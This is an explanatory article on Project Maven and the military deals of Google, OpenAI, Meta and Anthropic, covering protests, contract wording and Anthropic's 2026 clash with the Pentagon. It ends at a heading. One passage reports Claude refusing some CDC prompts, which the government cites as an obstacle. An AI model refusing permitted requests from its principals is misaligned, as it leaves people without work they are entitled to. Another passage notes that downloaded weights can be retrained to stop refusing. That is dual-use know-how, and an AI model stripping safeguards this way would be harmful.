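# Project Maven and the military partnerships of frontier AI companies

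## Google and Project Maven, 2017 to 2019

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence, starting with drone video. Google was an early supplier. When Google employees found out in early 2018, thousands signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff it would let the contract lapse. Other firms continued the work, and the programme grew into the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that the US military now uses to find, rank and assign targets.

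Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have since taken on military work. Defenders and critics of those decisions both cite the 2018 events at Google, though they often have different parts of the episode in mind.

### What Maven was for

The Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who founded Maven, recalled in Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) that three seven-person teams working constantly could get through about 15 percent of it. His founding memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), assigned a small team to supply algorithms for "object detection, classification, and alerts"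 in the campaign against the Islamic State. If the video project went well, the team was to apply similar technology to other areas of defense intelligence.

According to Allen (2017), an analyst of military AI, experts in industry and universities had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and where an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Reviewing drone footage met these criteria. Analysts counted cars and people by eye and typed the totals into a spreadsheet or slide, and nobody looked at most of the recordings.

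The project used ordinary computer vision. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team used them to train neural networks to identify the same kinds of object in new footage. The first list had 38 classes of object. Analysts tried early versions and reported problems to the developers. In early December 2017, a little over six months after the project started, analysts supporting real drone missions received the first algorithms. Allen put the cost at about $70 million.

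Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said, in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon and would complement the human operator. This seems a fair account of the 2017 software. A human decided whom to strike, but on evidence that the software had helped to sort, so counting cars was closer to that decision than it sounds. Allen noted that after a roadside bomb, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where that person went. He also noted that drone surveillance can help settle whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities and is therefore a lawful target.

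### Google's contract and how it came out

In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract through an intermediary, ECS Federal, rather than directly with the Pentagon. The terms barred press releases without mutual consent. Google's sales staff and scientists immediately discussed the publicity risk in emails that The Intercept later reported in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, called the subject "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, warned that the news "will eventually get out" and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, but Google made no announcement.

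News of Google's work on Project Maven spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018, and Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* made it public in March. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying open-source interfaces to TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review ...".

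Google did more than that defence suggested. According to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept, Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, worked with the military to improve its user interface, and considered "more challenging use-cases". None of this would have been necessary just to supply a free software library. The size of the deal is also in doubt. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that it was "only" worth $9 million, the figure most accounts repeat. In the email, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million, and expected spending on the programme to reach $250 million a year. Google declined to comment on the emails.

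### The protest

More than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by the time The New York Times reported on it on 4 April. The letter opens with the belief that Google "should not be in the business of war". The signatories asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (IT-Online, 2018).

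Management defended the contract and held sessions at which speakers argued for and against it. In mid-May, when the protest had close to 4,000 signatures, about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, or that Google should do no military work at all. Others were angrier about how executives had behaved. Google had promised an update on its ethics policy within weeks, and staff were still waiting. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* records that more than 90 academics backed the protest in an open letter, which also called for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

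On Friday 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". By then the letter had more than 4,000 signatures, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The existing contract would still run until it expired in March 2019, so staff did not get the cancellation they had asked for. Greene said Google would not choose the work today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, but she did not concede that the work was wrong. Sources passed her remarks to Gizmodo, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) repeats them.

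Google's written policy, its AI Principles, followed later in June. It listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy: weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"; technology likely to cause overall harm; and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

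This was less than the signatories wanted. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is also unclear whether the wording would have ruled out Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels objects in video is intelligence, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human steps separate the labeling from a missile strike. Google would decide such questions through internal review, and no customer, regulator or employee gained a right to enforce the rule.

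### Who took over the work

Google's handover of Maven was messier than the usual summary, that Palantir took the project over. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) published an email to staff from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, saying that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. That company would use Google's basic cloud computing, but not its AI services, for some of the workload. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor.

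According to Lawfare, the image-recognition algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended, and another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. From 2018, Palantir was one of a few organisations building a platform on which users could see Maven's detections alongside video and other data, and its prototype largely prevailed over the others. Late in 2019, according to The Next Web (2019), a source told Business Insider that Palantir was also building AI to analyse drone video, under the internal name "Tron". Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018, Microsoft and Amazon took over* reports that those two companies also took on Maven work, although Google's emails show that Amazon already had some Maven workloads in 2017.

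Palantir's platform became the Maven Smart System, and the programme expanded beyond drone video. It now also draws on satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other sources. Its operators can approve or reject a proposed target and send the decision straight to a weapons system. Funding for Project Maven reached $221 million in fiscal 2020. In March 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System, and in May the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract for the system from $480 million to $1.3 billion through 2029. Computer vision reportedly raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to about 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. Anthropic's Claude was later one of the models in the system.

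Competition had shrunk by 2023. Black described the 2017 contract as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) revealed a notice in which the Pentagon justified a purchase from Palantir without competition.

### The lessons people drew

The protesters and their supporters believed staff had shown that they could stop a contract. The timing supports this view, since management defended Maven until the resignations and then gave it up, and Greene named the backlash as the reason. However, the protest stopped only a renewal, and management learned from it too. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), one employee who had resigned over Maven says the company afterwards shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which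 made organising harder.

Sceptics replied that refusal only moves the work to another supplier. Two days before Greene's announcement, Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018) predicted in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* that the Pentagon "will hardly abandon" its advance into AI if Google withdrew. They were right about the programme as a whole. But Google's withdrawal may still have set the Pentagon back, since the firm that took over Google's algorithms was gone within about a year.

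 It is a weak answer, too, to people who resigned because they did not want to do the work themselves, whoever did it next.

A written rule seemed to offer a way to settle such disputes in advance. Within months, Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with the AI Principles. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reported that Google also lacked the necessary security clearances, so the rule may not have been decisive. Google alone had written the rule and could withdraw it. It removed the weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

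Robert Work drew the harshest conclusion, that Google had failed its country. In June 2018 he granted that Maven "might end up with us taking a shot", MeriTalk reported, but asked what employees would say if it saved 500 American lives, a hypothetical figure. He called Maven the "least objectionable" task the Pentagon could find. He also objected that Google had meanwhile opened an AI centre in China and said the Chinese military would use anything it produced, but he offered no evidence about the centre's output. Other speakers at the event doubted the use of lives saved as a measure. Christina Monaco, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked how many lives you save if you avoid an action, Defense One reported.

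Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has made a similar case for longer, and he has more to gain from it. When asked about reports that Palantir had taken on Maven, he said he would be "very proud" if they were true, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company’s relationship with government agencies*. In a 2026 manifesto, he and his coauthor argued that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons (Fortune, 2026).

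### Do AI professionals oppose military work?

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that tested whether the Google protesters were typical of their profession, as both camps tended to assume. In spring 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies and got 160 responses. Asked how they felt about working on an AI project with a Pentagon grant or contract, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative.

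Because "an AI project" could mean weather forecasting or missile guidance, the researchers also gave each respondent one of five invented contracts. Of those given a contract to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent of those given a contract for augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. The groups were small (21 and 19 people), but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant. Respondents given battlefield contracts most often said they would quietly avoid the project, and few in any group said they would resign or protest in public.

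The survey's response rate was 4 percent, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that the people who answered may well differ from those who did not. A second survey, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, had similar results. CSET later compared the two and noted that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects, with views varying by end use. This is evidence against united opposition within the profession, but it is compatible with strong opposition to a particular contract, especially one close to combat, and Maven was closer to combat than most.

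### Four questions for the later cases

The companies that came after Google in 2018 sold different products under different contracts, and a comparison with Maven can easily pick out the one feature that suits the argument. The same four questions therefore apply to each case:

1. What did the company supply, and for what use?
2. What written rule applied, and who could enforce it?
3. What did staff do, and what followed?
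4. Who else could do the work?

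## How OpenAI, Meta and Google dropped their limits on military use

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had written rules against at least some military uses of their AI. By February 2025, OpenAI had deleted its general ban, Meta had made a large exception to its own, and Google had removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Money was probably the main motive. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported that the companies were under pressure to show returns on huge investments in generative AI, and Pentagon contracts can bring in revenue for years. Investors had also begun to present defence work as patriotic, and layoffs across the industry had made staff more cautious about protesting.

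### OpenAI's policy change and the Anduril partnership

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy still barred customers from harming themselves or others and from developing or using weapons, but it omitted the words "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

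OpenAI first said that it wanted a clearer and more readable policy, which is hard to believe because the old ban was easier to understand than the new policy. It had a better reason in its existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson told Verdict that it was "not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work. That was a reason to make an exception for cyber defence, but OpenAI removed the whole category from its banned uses.

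Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the new wording would let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while saying it had no part in weapons. The same distinction would have allowed work on Maven. As with Google's AI Principles, only the company could enforce the rule. Even before the change, OpenAI had been unwilling to say whether it would apply the ban to the Pentagon.

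In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence contractor. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that US forces could "detect, assess and respond to" aerial attacks in real time. This is closer to firing a weapon than Maven's video labelling was, although the target is usually a machine.

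The announcement limited the work to protecting US and allied personnel from "unmanned drones and other aerial devices". On internal forums, OpenAI employees doubted that the limit would hold and asked how the company would keep the technology from being used against piloted aircraft. They had some reason to ask, because the announcement also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats (ASDNews, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, 2024). Management defended the partnership, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. OpenAI had many rivals for defence work by then, and Hays found Pentagon agencies testing models from Meta, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral.

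### Meta and downloadable weights

Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run them. Llama's terms of use banned military applications. In early November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised. Days later, it allowed US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, to use Llama, and argued that American open models should win out over Chinese ones. Meta had probably been arranging this exception with the contractors since before the Reuters report, although the timing makes it look like a response.

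A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer. Meta can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights, because the model then runs on the user's computers. The user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and Meta cannot recall the copy. Meta can sue for breach of the licence or refuse to supply later models, which may worry an American contractor but probably not a Chinese military institute. The old ban therefore restrained mainly people who were willing to obey it, and the exception allowed many of them to use the models for military work.

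In May 2025, Meta and Anduril announced they would build augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers. The headsets were for battlefield use, much like those in the contract that had divided respondents in CSET's 2020 survey. Neither decision led to a public staff protest like the one at Google in 2018.

### The prototype agreements of July 2025

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Dawn reported that the office had announced OpenAI's agreement in June, for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". These prototype agreements are flexible contracts for trial systems, and they fall outside the Pentagon's usual purchasing rules.

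The public learned little else about them until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet had obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models, advise it on AI strategy, train its staff, join its tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of future models. Google would also brief it on how adversaries use AI. The Pentagon could share test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. It hoped the companies would refine their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

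These contracts required company staff to work closely with the military, whereas with Maven only leaks had shown how closely Google's staff did so. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that companies which had signed up to build "autonomous systems" were in a weak position to announce firm limits on autonomous weapons later. Her criticism may be too harsh, since the phrase also covers many systems that are not weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, saw a conflict of interest in letting companies forecast the risks of their own products. But few outsiders know much about a model before its release.

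A disputed clause in contract version P00003 requests an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a military request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) also describes a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted that version the same day.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the executed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says it released a draft by mistake. But The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that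 confirmation. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the full signed contract. On either account, the Pentagon at least asked for a model that rarely refuses, and refusals are one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026 that the Pentagon could use its models on classified networks. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had said it was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Anthropic's position that week.

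OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The contract language published with them is looser. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat, pointed out in a letter to the defense secretary that no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons. If Pentagon policy did not require human control in some case, the contract clause would not either. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly called the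 added restrictions "window dressing".

OpenAI replied that the contract was only one of several safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud, where it can update the classifiers that screen requests, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the government's. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that this was stronger than Anthropic's approach because usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Meta's trouble with Llama supports her point about usage policies.

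OpenAI also claims that a cloud deployment cannot power fully autonomous weapons, but this is less convincing. Cloud deployment rules out a drone that carries the model on board, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a weapon with a data link.

The two sides also disagreed about what would happen if the rules changed. OpenAI said that the contract fixed surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, agreed that this seemed true of surveillance law, but he found nothing in the published text to stop the Pentagon from rewriting its own weapons policy. He added that nobody could judge the limits without the whole contract. OpenAI said government rules barred it from publishing the contract. The Intercept (2026) told its readers not to expect any proof. The released papers include an amendment dated 27 February with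 a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The papers for Google and xAI have no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

Altman soon conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed", and later that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, OpenAI published additional wording that bars the Pentagon from deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. Purchased location records had been a legal grey area and, reportedly, one of the main obstacles in Anthropic's talks. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the parties had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it. Bullock, quoted in *Sam Altman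 says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), calls the new text "a significant improvement" on surveillance and notes that it does not address autonomous weapons.

Staff helped bring about this change. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic before the deal, some publicly criticised the agreement, and some asked for independent lawyers to read the full contract. Customers were also switching to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, so it is hard to say how much of the change employees caused.

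Caitlin Kalinowski resigned on 7 March, after OpenAI had published the new wording. She had led hardware and robotics operations teams since November 2024, Oreskovic (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's (2026) correction of its own story, she was not a researcher and someone else headed the robotics division, although some headlines had called her OpenAI's robotics chief. She accepted that AI has a role in national security. But she said that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got", and called this "a governance concern first and foremost", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*. Her objection was narrower than that of most of the Google employees who resigned in 2018, who had wanted the company out of Maven altogether.

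Altman's broader defence was that elected governments, not technology executives, should decide how the state uses AI. OpenAI built its later rules on the same idea. In July, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that also cover the Pentagon agreement. They rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but such judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People may instead set the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance. A weapon that then chose and attacked each target on its own could satisfy the principles, though it would be fully autonomous in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also declined to exclude targeting or offensive operations as categories, but promised to scrutinise targeting systems more closely. The company maintains that this is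 consistent with its February red lines.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, still bans weapons development and use and requires the company's approval for any national security work, but it also lets the company grant exceptions case by case. Caroline Zier, a Pentagon veteran, now leads OpenAI's work on military limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI says it could end its contract with the Pentagon if the Pentagon broke the terms.

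### Google's reversal

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI unit Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to that end. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

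In late April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. The known wording of the agreement differs from OpenAI's in several places.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | "shall not be intentionally used" for it | "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
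| Autonomous weapons | May not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

The experts Nolan consulted said that "should not" puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. On his reading, Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published a smaller part of its contract, and that other clauses may undercut the published ones.

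### Why the staff letter failed

Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000, a quarter of the number who had signed in 2018. Management replied in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so.

The protest was smaller partly because fewer people knew there was anything to protest. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating or had signed, and that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. After Maven, the company had closed many of the mailing lists and forums where employees used to share such news. Years of layoffs had also made workers easier to replace, or at least more afraid that they were, and managers now hoped AI could do some of the engineers' work.

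Management could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Competition cannot fully explain the decision, because Google had rivals for the Maven work in 2018 and gave it up anyway. The risk of refusing had changed more. In 2018 Google stood to lose one small contract and perhaps some later ones. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon order its own staff and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Management therefore had a strong argument that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. That argument explains why Google signed, but not why it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI had obtained two months earlier.

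On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. All eight agreements allow "lawful operational use". The Pentagon said that having many suppliers would keep it from depending on any one.

In her July letter, Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond that phrase, and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* offered expertise and tools to the public bodies that oversee such work, but those bodies can hardly check limits they have not seen. Warren also cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way. Anthropic was the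 only one of the four July 2025 companies missing from the list.

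## Anthropic's military work and its break with the Pentagon

Anthropic was missing from the Pentagon's May 2026 list because it had refused to give up two prohibitions. Until then it had been a willing supplier. In 2024 it made exceptions to its usage policy for government customers, and that November it partnered with Palantir and Amazon to supply its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, Claude ran in Amazon's cloud for top-secret material, and Pentagon staff used it through Palantir's interfaces, mostly to sort large amounts of raw intelligence.

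One of those interfaces was the Maven Smart System. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Claude was in the system, and on classified networks, from July 2025. Google had left Project Maven over its work on drone video. The programme now ran partly on Claude, and this time Anthropic's management had sought the work.

### What Anthropic supplied and what it could control

Anthropic and the government later fought over this arrangement in court but agreed on most of the facts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive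 cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. After it handed over a model and the Pentagon and the cloud providers tested and approved it, Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The prohibitions were contractual, and Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from the press, a whistleblower or one of its partners. But Anthropic also trains its models to refuse certain requests, and the Pentagon cannot simply delete that training. The Pentagon's case against the company came to depend largely on this influence.

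The Pentagon does not seem to have considered the prohibitions dangerous at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later one of the July 2025 prototype agreements. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

On 13 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported that Anthropic then contacted Palantir with concerns about how the military had used the model, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026).

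Official documents confirm part of this story. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to a Pentagon software vendor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record link the episode to the Maduro raid, and that Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding. Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and his memo called it "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Still, the Pentagon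 had some reason to worry that a supplier who asked about one secret operation might ask about another while it was under way.

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. His order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Fox News reported that the military confirmed it was using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans make the final decisions. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Maven Smart System helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly still ran Claude at the time.

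One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials speaking to the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The officials' explanations could all be true, since software that ranks targets from old data leaves more errors for a human reviewer to catch.

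Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. His not knowing is believable, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models, but it is uncomfortable for a company that relied on a usage policy to keep those models from causing harm. Neither prohibition would have covered the strike if a human approved it.

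### The ultimatum and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language, in a tone Judge Lin found consistently respectful. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

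By mid-February the Pentagon was considering cutting ties with Anthropic, according to an unnamed senior official in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports that the official called it impractical to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic and said OpenAI, Google and xAI had been more willing.

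Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

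At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page memo setting out the risk is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

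### The case on each side

The Pentagon argued that it could not plan operations around a tool that might not do what commanders needed. Elected officials and the officers under them, not a software company, answer for how the country fights. Joel Thayer made this argument in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

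For example, Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the prohibitions. The government also cited Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The Pentagon had come to depend on Claude, which made any refusal more serious. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic was indispensable and that they might lose access.

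Anthropic defended its two prohibitions on different grounds. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable for them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on research to improve their reliability. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on democratic grounds. AI can combine the records of movements and web browsing that the government buys without a warrant into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract for "all lawful uses" would therefore allow much of what Anthropic feared. The company supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so this prohibition did not protect people outside the United States. Amodei also denied that Anthropic had ever objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its models "in an ad hoc manner".

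The Pentagon is right that a supplier should not approve operations one at a time. Michael's account of the December meeting is the best evidence that Anthropic might have wanted to do so, but the call he described was for an exception to a written rule, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. The CDC example is weaker evidence because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

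Anthropic's argument about weapons also has a gap, because the Pentagon can test a model's reliability for itself. Anthropic's doubts are a good reason to warn the Pentagon but a less obvious reason to forbid the use. Amodei answered that Anthropic understood how its own models fail. The argument about surveillance does not depend on how well Claude works, and better models would strengthen that argument.

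### How the dispute differed from Google's in 2018

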